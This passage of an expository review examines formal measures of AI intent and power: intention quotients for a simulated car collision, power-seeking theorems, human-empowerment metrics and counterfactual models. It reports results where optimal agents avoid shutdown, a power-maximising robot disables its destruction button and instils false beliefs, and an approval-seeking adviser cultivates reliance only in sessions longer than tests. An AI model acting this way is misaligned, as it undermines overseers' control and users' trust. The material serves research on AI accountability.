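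There are three ways to produce the scenarios. An expert can propose them, for example by asking what the car would have done on a drier road or with an earlier view of the pedestrian, but this takes a lot of the expert's time. A program can vary some of the state variables within ranges that someone has chosen. The 2023 paper lists the car's position and speed among the variables to change, but the thesis keeps the original sequence of positions and speeds and changes only background conditions that stay fixed during a run, such as the size of a puddle. The third way uses a measure of distance between states and accepts any possible trace that stays close to the real one at every step. Such a measure can be derived from the structure of the MDP alone, but this takes a lot of computation, and it may be hard to explain to a court why two states count as close.

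### The crosswalk collision

The paper applies the method to its crosswalk accident, which involves a slippery road and a parked truck. The comparison set excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Both the paper and the thesis define a collision as the car and the pedestrian being within 5 metres of each other along the road or across it. Read literally, this would include a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in the same lane, so "or" is presumably a mistake for "and".

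On the real trace, the car's intention quotient was 0.73 and its average scope of agency was only 0.18. Its policy was close to the most dangerous one available, but the safest policy would not have done much better on that road. The scope was too far below 0.5 for the method to give a verdict, so varied scenarios were added in batches of five. The start and end of the slippery stretch, its slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck were drawn at random from fixed ranges. The figures below are averages over five repetitions.

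| Traces, including the real one | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | – |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 traces, both numbers reached their thresholds, and the authors concluded that the car showed evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian. This conclusion was correct. The authors had written the car's program, and according to a footnote in the thesis, the car drives to the end of the street and takes any opportunity to hit the pedestrian on the way.

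The scope of 0.18 describes the actual accident and means that even a careful driver would probably have had trouble avoiding it. The figure of 0.84 comes mostly from varied scenarios with drier roads and clearer views, where the car could have avoided the pedestrian and did not try. Those scenarios are reasonable evidence of the car's aims, much as a poisoner's other attempts are relevant even if the last victim was already dying. But the car's scope to prevent this particular collision remains 0.18, however many scenarios the investigator adds.

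The authors then compared this car with two others on the same trace. The second drives as fast as possible with almost no regard for the pedestrian, and the third drives carefully.

| Agent | Traces used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to hit the pedestrian | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Drives as fast as possible | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
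| Drives carefully | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional |

The real trace alone was not enough to tell the three agents apart with any confidence, but their collision probabilities already differed widely in a single varied scenario with a high scope. The ordering is correct, and it is encouraging that the fast driver was not ranked next to the one trying to cause harm. However, the authors wrote all three programs, invented the accident and chose the thresholds. The thesis acknowledges that the experiment only illustrates the method, and that a proper validation would compare its results with people's judgements of the same agents.

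### Which policies count as alternatives

Excluding policies that stop for no reason seems fair. Otherwise, the safest policy in the comparison set might be to leave the car parked, and every driver would look reckless by comparison. An investigator can also exclude policies that no agent could have found, such as the one that sends the cart an unknown six-digit code. But the result can depend entirely on which policies are left in the set.

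If Far is 20 metres from the crossing and the investigator applies a similar rule to exclude braking there, only go-go and go-brake remain. The lowest chance of a collision from Far is then 0.4, which go-brake achieves, so its quotient at Far falls from 0.47 to 0. If instead the traffic code forbids going in Near and the investigator excludes unlawful policies, only go-brake and brake-brake remain. Go-brake is then the more dangerous of the two, so its quotient at Far rises to 1. The cart's program and its chance of hitting someone are the same in all three cases.

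Removing policies from the comparison set never widens the range between p_max and p_min, so it never increases the scope of agency. This gives some protection against hasty accusations. In the traffic-code example, the average scope over the trace drops to 0.18, which is too low for any verdict. But a smaller set can also protect an agent that doesn't deserve it. With early braking excluded, the average scope is 0.40, and even go-go, which does the most dangerous thing in every state, no longer counts as intentional under the 0.5 threshold.

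A manufacturer would therefore have good reason to argue that early braking is unrealistic, perhaps because customers would not buy a cart that keeps stopping. Whether to accept that argument depends on what we can reasonably expect of a cart near a crossing, which a model checker cannot determine. An investigator should state the comparison set before calculating anything, give reasons for each exclusion, and report how the result changes without that exclusion.

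### Which states and scenarios count

It is unclear whether the trace should include its final state, Hit. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the trace as ending in the target set, which would include Hit, but in an example they describe it as the states before the collision. At Hit the collision has already happened and no policy can change that, so p_max and p_min are both 1 and the scope is 0. Counting this state lowers the average scope from 1.16 / 2 = 0.58 to 1.16 / 3 = 0.39. The quotient over the trace does not change, because Hit has no weight. But with a threshold of 0.5, including Hit changes the verdict on go-go from "intentional" to "not enough evidence".

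The starting point of the trace has a similar effect. If the trace began one step earlier, in a depot from which every action leads to Far, the depot would also have a scope of 0.76, and the average without Hit would rise to 0.64. The simplest remedy is to leave out the final state and set the starting point by a rule, such as when the cart's sensors could first detect the person.

The final state also weakens the definition of commitment that the thesis adds. The thesis calls an agent committed to an outcome if, from some point in the trace onwards, its intention quotient stays high for as long as the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. At Hit the outcome is already certain, so the condition holds automatically. An investigator who started from Hit would find every policy committed to a collision, including brake-brake.

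When a program generates varied scenarios, it introduces a selection effect. Each scenario must end in the event under investigation, which keeps it comparable with the accident but leaves out the runs in which the agent avoided harm. An agent that prevents most accidents by acting early therefore gets little credit for doing so. Brake-go is the most affected. It goes straight from Far to Clear nine times in ten, and its quotient on that trace is 0.05. Its average quotient over all runs, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.09, well inside the non-intentional range. Over only the runs that end in Hit, the average is 0.38, which is undecided.

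Sampling also stops as soon as the numbers pass their thresholds, and the crosswalk results show signs of this. The scope of agency depends on the states and the comparison set, not on the agent's own policy, so three agents tested on scenarios from the same ranges should have roughly the same average scope. The undecided agent had 0.64 after 100 traces, while the other two stopped at 0.52 and 0.50, just after reaching the threshold. Those two had quotients of 0.86 and 0.14, far enough from the thresholds that more traces would probably not have changed either verdict. A policy with a long-run quotient of 0.73 would be at greater risk of a wrong verdict. With batches of five and a limit of 100, it would have about twenty chances to drift above 0.75 by luck, and the inquiry would end the first time it did. Clinical trials that stop at the first good result have the same problem, and fixing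 the number of scenarios in advance would avoid it.

### Hurry or an aim to harm

An agent can have a quotient of 1 without aiming at harm. Go-go gave the smallest loss for the owner who loses 1 unit by braking and 1 unit by a collision, so a cart trained to minimise those losses would adopt it, even though its training penalises collisions. This cart would have the same quotient as one built to run people over, and on the trace Far, Near, Hit, the method would count the collision as intentional for both.

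The law usually distinguishes between these cases. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. It also quotes a test under which an agent intends an effect if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. By this test, the cart built to hit people intends the collision and the cart that is saving time does not, because only the first fails if the person jumps clear.

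*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) turns a similar idea into a formal test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Applying the test to the carts means supposing that braking would lead to just as many collisions as going. The cart that is saving time would still prefer to go, because braking loses it a unit and gains it nothing. For the cart built to hit people, braking would be just as good as going.

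This test distinguishes the two carts, but the investigator must also know the agent's goals, or be able to change its surroundings and see how its behaviour adapts. The behavioural version agrees with the version based on goals only if the agent finds the best policy after every such change. A cart with a fixed program does not adapt, so someone would have to retrain it. Ward and colleagues also note that their definition covers only direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome. Some legal systems also recognise indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects of what someone wanted. The time-saving cart, with a 0.8 chance of a collision, might come close to indirect intent.

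*Towards Responsible AI* concedes that the method may label a negligent or faulty system as intentional. One of its two replies is that some faulty systems are "functionally equivalent" to harmful ones. If a car misreads 30 as 80 on speed signs, and so speeds only in slow zones, it puts other road users in the same danger as a car that means to speed. This is a fair reason to recall the car but a weaker reason to say that it intended to speed, and one of the method's aims was to distinguish negligent from intentional harm.

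The more useful reply is the thesis's prediction that negligence and recklessness produce intention quotients in the middle of the range, especially in varied scenarios. A driver who wanted to hit the pedestrian would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable, while a reckless driver would carry on regardless. The fast driver's quotient of 0.53 fits this prediction.

The reply works only if the model contains situations in which hurrying and trying to cause harm call for different actions, and the cart's model has none. Add a state called Kerb, in which the person has not yet stepped into the road. Going takes the cart safely past, and braking brings it to Near just as the person steps out. The time-saving cart goes, so its quotient at Kerb is 0, while the cart built to hit people brakes there and then goes, for a quotient of 1. On the varied scenario Kerb, Near, Hit, the time-saving cart's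 quotient is 0.4 / 1.2, or 0.33. Averaged with the real trace, this gives 0.67, which is no longer enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour. (The time-saving cart would never follow that trace itself, but a varied scenario only has to be possible under some choice of actions.)

The method would never reach Kerb, though. On the real trace, the time-saving cart already has a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.58, so the inquiry ends with a verdict of intentional behaviour before anyone generates a varied scenario. Investigators could prevent this by always including scenarios in which an innocent motive and a harmful one lead to different actions, even when the first trace passes the thresholds.

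The thesis's treatment of avoidance shows another difficulty with the middle of the range. If we ask whether the agent was trying to avoid a collision instead of cause one, the scope stays the same and the quotient becomes 1 − ρ, because the chance of avoiding Hit is 1 minus the chance of reaching it. Go-brake, with a quotient of 0.31 for causing a collision, has a quotient of 0.69 for avoiding one. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, "evidence of non-intentional behaviour" towards a collision is therefore the same finding as evidence of trying to avoid it. The quotient of a driver who was indifferent to the pedestrian would often fall between the thresholds, in the category "not enough evidence".

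That label is misleading for the fast driver. After 100 traces, its quotient seemed to have settled at about 0.53, and its scope was the highest of the three. The ample evidence suggested that the driver neither sought the collision nor made much effort to prevent it. A fourth verdict, for agents with a high scope and a stable, intermediate quotient, would come closer to describing the recklessness and negligence that the authors set out to identify.

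The machine's exact state of mind may matter less for some legal purposes. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law should attribute the conduct of AI systems to identifiable human principals, using existing doctrines such as an employer's liability for employees. They propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. An intention quotient could serve as evidence in that decision without having to prove intent on its own. Cano Córdoba's thesis leaves open who is responsible and who should pay.

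### What the investigator must have

The method requires a correct model of everything relevant to the accident, and the authors acknowledge that such models are often unavailable. They hope that realistic driving simulators and digital twins (detailed computer models of particular physical systems) will provide them. For models too large to solve exactly, they suggest statistical model checking, which estimates the probabilities from simulated runs and needs less computation but is less precise.

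The agent's policy may be harder to obtain than the model. If the controller is a neural network, someone must first translate it into a table of states and actions, at least for the part of the model near the accident. Observing the agent can supply part of this table. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built their policy tables by watching 1,500 episodes of a cooking game, but their approach can't be used to reason about courses of action that never occurred in those episodes. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also mention inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains an agent's behaviour. According to the thesis, this technique could give wrong results for an agent trained to hide its goals.

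## Measuring ability over many goals

Scope of agency measures power over one outcome, which must be chosen first. After an accident the choice is obvious, but a designer who wants to know how much power a machine has, or how much it leaves to the people around it, may have no particular harm in mind. Some philosophers instead define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money gives a person power because it helps with most things they might want, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most goals are harder to reach.

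### Average success over random goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this view into a formula for MDPs. They bring back the reward, but use it to stand for a goal that the agent might have. A reward function R gives every state a number, and V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected total that the agent can collect from state s with discount factor γ. Averaging over reward functions drawn from some distribution gives

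POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E_R[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, since the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the agent can move in one step from s to any of k final states, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent goes to the final state with the highest reward and stays there, so its POWER at s is the expected value of the highest of k draws, which is k/(k + 1). This is 1/2 with one final state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Each additional final state adds less, from about 0.17 for the second to less than 0.01 for the tenth.

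The cart has two final states, but it cannot choose between them with certainty. If γ is close to 1, the rewards of Far and Near hardly matter, and the best policy is go-go when Hit has the higher reward and brake-brake when Clear does. Averaging over the random rewards gives

POWER = 1/2 + (p_max − p_min) / 6,

which is 0.627 at Far and 0.567 at Near. With only two possible endings, POWER is the scope of agency on a different scale. The two measures come apart when there are more endings.

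### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues ask whether agents with very different goals would tend to move towards states with high POWER. The answer could depend entirely on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only a dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many support it as contradict it.

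For example, suppose that a game of Pac-Man can end with the player being caught by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and that the rewards for these endings are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Being caught has the reward of 10 in two of the six possible orders, and eating a fruit has it in the other four, so staying alive is optimal twice as often as dying.

The general theorem requires a symmetry in the MDP. Swapping some pairs of states must turn the set of futures open to the agent after one action into part of the larger set open after the other. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states involved. When these conditions hold, the action with more futures is optimal for most reward functions and leads to at least as much POWER for most of them, whatever the value of γ. The cart at Near does not meet the conditions. Going leads to Hit with probability 0.8, but no action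 leads to Clear with probability 0.8, so swapping Hit and Clear does not turn one action into the other. For the cart, half of the rearrangements favour braking and half favour going.

Exact copies are hard to find in a world with irregular randomness. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another theorem, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. It requires copies only among the patterns of states in which the agent could remain for ever. It follows that if there are at least three states where the agent could stay for good, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Designers often model shutdown as a state with no exit, and in such a model most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

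Seeking POWER is not always optimal, though. In a counterexample from the same paper, going north leads to a choice of three final states, and going north-east leads more quickly to a choice of two of them. North has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is optimal only when the state that only north leads to has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. For the other goals, the agent reaches the best final state sooner by going north-east.

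### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Trained agents rarely follow an optimal policy, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker condition. They treat the process that produces a decision as a function of some setting, such as the reward function used in training. The process is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if a single rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then among all the rearrangements of any one setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

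Many procedures are retargetable without maximising anything exactly. One example is a simple learning program that tries the five opening moves in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and then repeats whichever seemed best. One of the moves is to climb down the ladder, and at least four times as many reward settings lead the program to one of the other four moves as to this one. A program that climbs down regardless of the reward is not retargetable.

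A program can also be too weak to retarget. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the game's first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will leave to fetch a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. The argument from retargetability answers the objection about optimality, but someone must still show that a particular training process is retargetable over final outcomes, which takes several pages of proof even for the video game.

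POWER, like p_min for the cart with the six-digit code, counts policies that the agent could never find. Turner and colleagues deal with this by replacing the best policy in the formula with the one the agent would come up with for each goal. In their example, an agent can reach five final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform random rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that knows everything except those two actions scores 3/4, the expected highest reward among three states, and one that knows everything scores 5/6.

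### Whether all goals should count equally

Counting rearrangements gives them all equal weight, but designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses equal treatment to model ignorance, since someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another. Tarsney works with decision trees and goals defined over final outcomes, which avoids the assumption that agents add up rewards step by step. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that in many situations nobody can rank the options by power without knowing something about the agent's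 goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical, and argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent may not pursue something useful for its goals, because it has several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank for it, even with no risk of getting caught. An agent might also want some power without wanting so much that it would be catastrophic for others.

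These are good objections to predicting what an agent will do from what would be useful to it, and Turner and colleagues say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The objections are weaker against using POWER to measure what an agent could do, but someone must still choose a distribution, and that choice can change the result.

### How much ability people keep

Similar measures can describe the people who live or work with a machine. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced one of the earliest, empowerment, in 2005. It is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from a person's actions to later states. Roughly, it measures how much information the person could send, by acting on the world, to an observer who saw only the resulting states. In a deterministic world, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in a given number of steps.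 Empowerment can be calculated without a list of goals, but it depends on the number of steps. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it never converges as the number of steps grows, because its value depends on whether that number is odd or even.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count attainable goals instead. They use a stochastic game, which is an MDP in which several agents choose actions. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. For each goal g, a robot estimates V(s, g), the probability that the person would reach it from state s if they tried. The estimate assumes that people act partly from habit, tend to choose better actions without always finding the best one, and have fixed beliefs about how others will behave, including beliefs about social norms. The person's power is

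W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ,

where Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

One experiment used the measure as the objective for a robot in a small grid world. A locked door separated a person from a goal that the robot was not given, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help without guessing what someone wants, at least in a world with one person and one obvious obstacle.

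In the 2025 paper, some parts of the formula were choices of convenience. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive it from axioms about how a person's power should depend on the chance of attaining each goal:

- the names of the goals make no difference;
- raising the chance of any goal raises power, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing;
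- if two situations differ in some goals, a goal that is equally attainable in both does not affect which gives more power;
- moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power;
- delaying all goals equally does not change which of two situations gives more power;
- the power from two unrelated activities adds up.

The formula above, with ζ greater than 1, is the only one that satisfies all the axioms, apart from the choice of units. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of ability. The preference for reliable goals is the easiest axiom to dispute. With ζ = 2, one certain goal counts twice as much as two goals with a 50% chance each, and someone who likes risk might reject that weighting.

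The 2026 paper tests the formula by working out what a robot that tries to increase people's power would do in simple situations. Such a robot would limit the number of options it offers. The best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β measures how reliably a person picks the option they want. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. With the same values, a menu of twenty would be worth 0.65 bits, hardly more than a menu of two, because the person would often pick the wrong item.

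The robot would also ask for confirmation. With a 10 per cent error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, asking once raises the discounted chance that the person gets what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly.

Other results are less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases their measure of people's total power. But few people would feel more powerful after a robot disabled the button that destroys it, so this result also counts against the measure.

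### What a person can guarantee

A machine that only gives advice can also reduce what people are able to do. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an adviser's message with probability ε at each step and otherwise acts on a plan that takes no account of it. The person's power is what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For a utility function u, which scores how well things go for the person, the guarantee from state x is

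W_u(x, ε) = max over plans π of [ min over the adviser's messages σ of V_u^{π,σ}(x, ε) ],

where V is the expected discounted total of u.

Suppose a driver in the cart wants to avoid a collision and always plans to brake, but has an adviser who always says to go. If the driver follows the advice with probability ε at each step, the chance of Hit from Far is (0.1 + 0.9ε)(0.4 + 0.4ε). This chance is 0.04 if the driver ignores the advice, 0.16 if the driver follows it a quarter of the time, and 0.33 if the driver follows it half the time.

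Oberman uses a separate guarantee for every utility function rather than an average over goals, because critics see the choice of distribution as the weak point of the power-seeking theorems. One situation gives at least as much power as another only if its guarantee is at least as high for every utility function. This leaves some pairs unranked, such as a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. POWER and empowerment turn this partial ranking into a single number, and in Oberman's account such measures can disagree only about pairs it leaves unranked.

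If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, relying more on the adviser never raises any of the guarantees and usually lowers some. This is true even if the adviser is helpful, because the measure is based on the worst messages the adviser could send. Oberman compares the measure to the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. A separate calculation of the person's actual loss accounts for any real help the adviser gives.

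The adviser can also increase ε over time. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser that seeks the user's approval can give up 0.1 units of approval in one round to close 1 per cent of the gap between the user's present reliance and full reliance. Greater reliance earns it more approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95 and reliance that starts from zero in each session, the best strategy never includes this exchange in sessions of 15 rounds, but it does in sessions of 16. Testing the adviser in short sessions could therefore miss what it would do in longer ones.

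### Influence that serves no goal

Empowerment and goal attainment sound like two ways of measuring the same thing. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a connection that runs in only one direction. It goes through goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If no run can satisfy two goals at once and all goals are equally likely beforehand, then

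minimum set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

The minimum empowerment a person can have rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, so someone who can attain almost any goal on a list must also have a good deal of empowerment. High empowerment, however, does not guarantee that a person can attain any of the goals.

In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can give the person a board of seven working switches that have nothing to do with the goals, while blocking every route to the goals. The person then has 9 bits of empowerment but can't reach any goal. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and let the person reach any of the four goals, but this gives only 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first option.

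Goal revelation can also be misleading in another way. Suppose an interface has two buttons, each of which delivers the intended result 90 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the wires, the user never gets the intended result, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can work out what the user wanted.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The inequalities held in every state. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 58 per cent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the minimum set by attainment in 42 per cent. Chance would give 2 per cent, so the measures are clearly related, but a robot would often act differently depending on which one it used. These environments also made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal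 and there were no useless switches.

### Which goals to count

These measures don't require naming a harm, so they are useful before an accident, when nobody can list everything that might go wrong. But they depend on which goals someone counts and how. For example, on the icy road, every policy gives a 0.8 chance of a collision, so the scope of agency is 0. If a cart that misses the person there can deliver its parcel to any one of ten doors, its POWER with γ close to 1 is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 10/11 = 0.58. This is slightly more than the 0.57 of the original cart at Near, which could halve the chance of a collision by braking.

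Counting attainable goals gives the same ranking. If the cart always finds the best action and delay is not discounted, the icy cart has 0.8² + 10 × 0.2² = 1.04 effective goals, and the original cart at Near has 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the modeller merges the ten doors into one state, Delivered, the icy cart's POWER falls to 0.5 and its count to 0.68, and both rankings reverse. The icy cart's scope of agency over the collision is 0 in both models.

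A robot that maximises a count of attainable goals could raise its score by influencing which goals go on the list, a problem that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also raise. Oberman's measure avoids the list by keeping every utility function, but it leaves some situations unranked. Anyone who reports a single figure for an agent's power should therefore publish the list of outcomes behind it, just as an accident investigator should publish the comparison set.

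## What would have happened in the particular case

Scope of agency and the measures of power over many goals describe what an agent could do before chance outcomes are settled. The person in hospital may want to know something narrower, which is whether this cart would have missed them that day if it had braked and all else, including chance, had been the same. Courts often need to answer such questions too. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, point to medical malpractice cases, in which a patient must show that proper care would have prevented the injury. If accountability works like this, it needs counterfactuals, which an MDP's transition probabilities do not determine. Varied scenarios do not supply them either, because each scenario has new chance outcomes.

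### The same luck with a different action

Suppose the log shows that the cart went in Near and hit the person. Braking in Near leads to Clear with probability 0.6, but the probability that braking would have saved this person may be different. The 0.6 covers all visits to Near, including the one in five in which going does no harm, and in this run going did harm.

Each visit to Near falls into one of four groups, depending on whether going and braking would each lead to Hit or Clear. Let x be the share of visits in which going would lead to Hit and braking would lead to Clear. Going leads to Hit in 0.8 of all visits, so both actions would lead to Hit in 0.8 − x. Braking leads to Hit in 0.4 of all visits, so only braking would lead to Hit in x − 0.4. Both would lead to Clear in the remaining 0.6 − x. None of these shares can be negative, so x must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Since going did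 lead to Hit, the chance that braking would have avoided it is x / 0.8, which can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Going leads to | Braking leads to | Lowest x | Independent luck | Highest x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Hit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Hit | Clear | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Clear | Hit | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Clear | Clear | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Chance that braking would have avoided this collision | | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

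The middle column assumes that the luck affecting the cart when it goes is unrelated to the luck affecting it when it brakes. The right answer is 0.6 only under this assumption. All three columns reproduce the cart's transition probabilities exactly, and we cannot tell which is correct from any number of test runs, because the cart either goes or brakes in each run.

The difference could decide a lawsuit. If a civil court asks whether braking would more probably than not have prevented the injury, it would find for the victim at a probability of 0.6 and against the victim at exactly 0.5.

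More generally, if the harm had probability p under the action taken, and the alternative avoids harm with probability q, the range runs from

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) to min(1, q / p).

The range is narrow when the harm was nearly certain. If going had led to Hit with probability 0.95, the answer would lie between 0.58 and 0.63.

A more detailed state can sometimes settle what more runs cannot. Imagine two roads where four people in five walk slowly, and a cart that doesn't brake always hits a slow walker and never a quick one. On the first road, braking saves half of the slow walkers, and quick walkers are safe either way. On the second, braking saves three-quarters of the slow walkers but delays the cart just enough to hit every quick one. The transition probabilities are the same on both roads, with a 0.8 chance of a collision if the cart goes and 0.4 if it brakes. Yet the chance that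 braking would have saved someone the cart hit by going is 0.5 on the first road and 0.75 on the second. An engineer who recorded walking speeds could tell the roads apart by braking for a few quick walkers, ideally using dummies.

Suppose the cart also chose to go in Far. Going there always leads to Near, so we learn nothing from that step about the luck in Far, and the ordinary probabilities still apply. If the luck in each step is independent, braking in Far alone would have avoided the collision with probability 0.9, and braking in both states with probability 0.95 to 0.975. The 0.9 is lower than the ordinary figure of 0.92 for brake-go because, with this run's luck, a cart that goes in Near is certain to hit. If the log instead shows that the cart braked in Far and reached Near anyway, only braking in Near could still have avoided the collision, and the range is 0.5 to 0.75 again.

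### Structural causal models

To give a counterfactual a definite answer, researchers add a structural causal model to the MDP. It writes the next state as a fixed function of the present state, the action and a hidden random factor:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t),

where u_t contains all the luck in step t. An analyst first uses what happened to update the probabilities of the different values of u_t, then changes the action, and finally applies f to find the new outcome. Each column of the table above is a small model of this kind, in which u_t is the type of visit.

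The choice of f can matter even more than it does for the cart. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, one action leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. We can produce these outcomes by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of these lengths for each action, drawing a random number and seeing which piece it falls in. The order of the pieces doesn't affect the transition probabilities, but it can change what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose the first action led to state 2. If the pieces are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the second action would certainly have led to state 3. If they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would certainly have led to state 4.

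State 3 is a strange answer, since the second action makes it less likely and leaves the chance of state 2 unchanged. To exclude such results, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the action taken and p′_i its probability under the alternative. If i occurred, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

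p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i.

In other words, the alternative must favour j more than it favours i. In the example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so state 4 remains possible and state 3 does not.

With only two outcomes and two actions, stability is enough to determine the counterfactual probability. Because braking makes Clear more likely, stability implies that it can never turn a run that would have ended in Clear into one that ends in Hit. The third row of the cart's table must therefore be 0, and the chance that braking would have avoided the collision is 0.5.

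### The Gumbel-max model

With more than two outcomes, stability alone may leave several answers open. Oberst and Sontag therefore choose a specific mechanism that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model. For each possible next state j, it draws a number u_j evenly between 0 and 1 and converts it to g_j = −log(−log u_j), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The next state is the one with the highest value of

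log P(s, a, j) + g_j.

This procedure reproduces any list of transition probabilities. The numbers g_j represent the luck and stay the same when the analyst changes the action.

For the cart in Near, the outcome of each action depends only on the difference D = g_Hit − g_Clear. Going leads to Hit when D is above log(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39, which happens with probability 0.8. Braking leads to Hit when D is above log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, which happens with probability 0.4. Any D that causes a collision when the cart brakes therefore also causes one when it goes. Braking would have prevented half of the collisions that happen after going, namely those where D is between the two thresholds.

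In larger models, a computer estimates the answer by sampling. The simplest method is to draw many sets of Gumbel numbers, discard those that would not have produced the recorded outcome, and apply the rest to the new action.

Oberst and Sontag tried this on a simulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient had four vital signs and could receive three treatments. The simulator discharged patients once all their vital signs were normal and treatment had stopped. Patients died if three or more signs were abnormal at once. Oberst and Sontag used a nearly optimal policy to treat 1,000 simulated patients. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, learned an MDP from the remaining data, and used it to derive a new policy.

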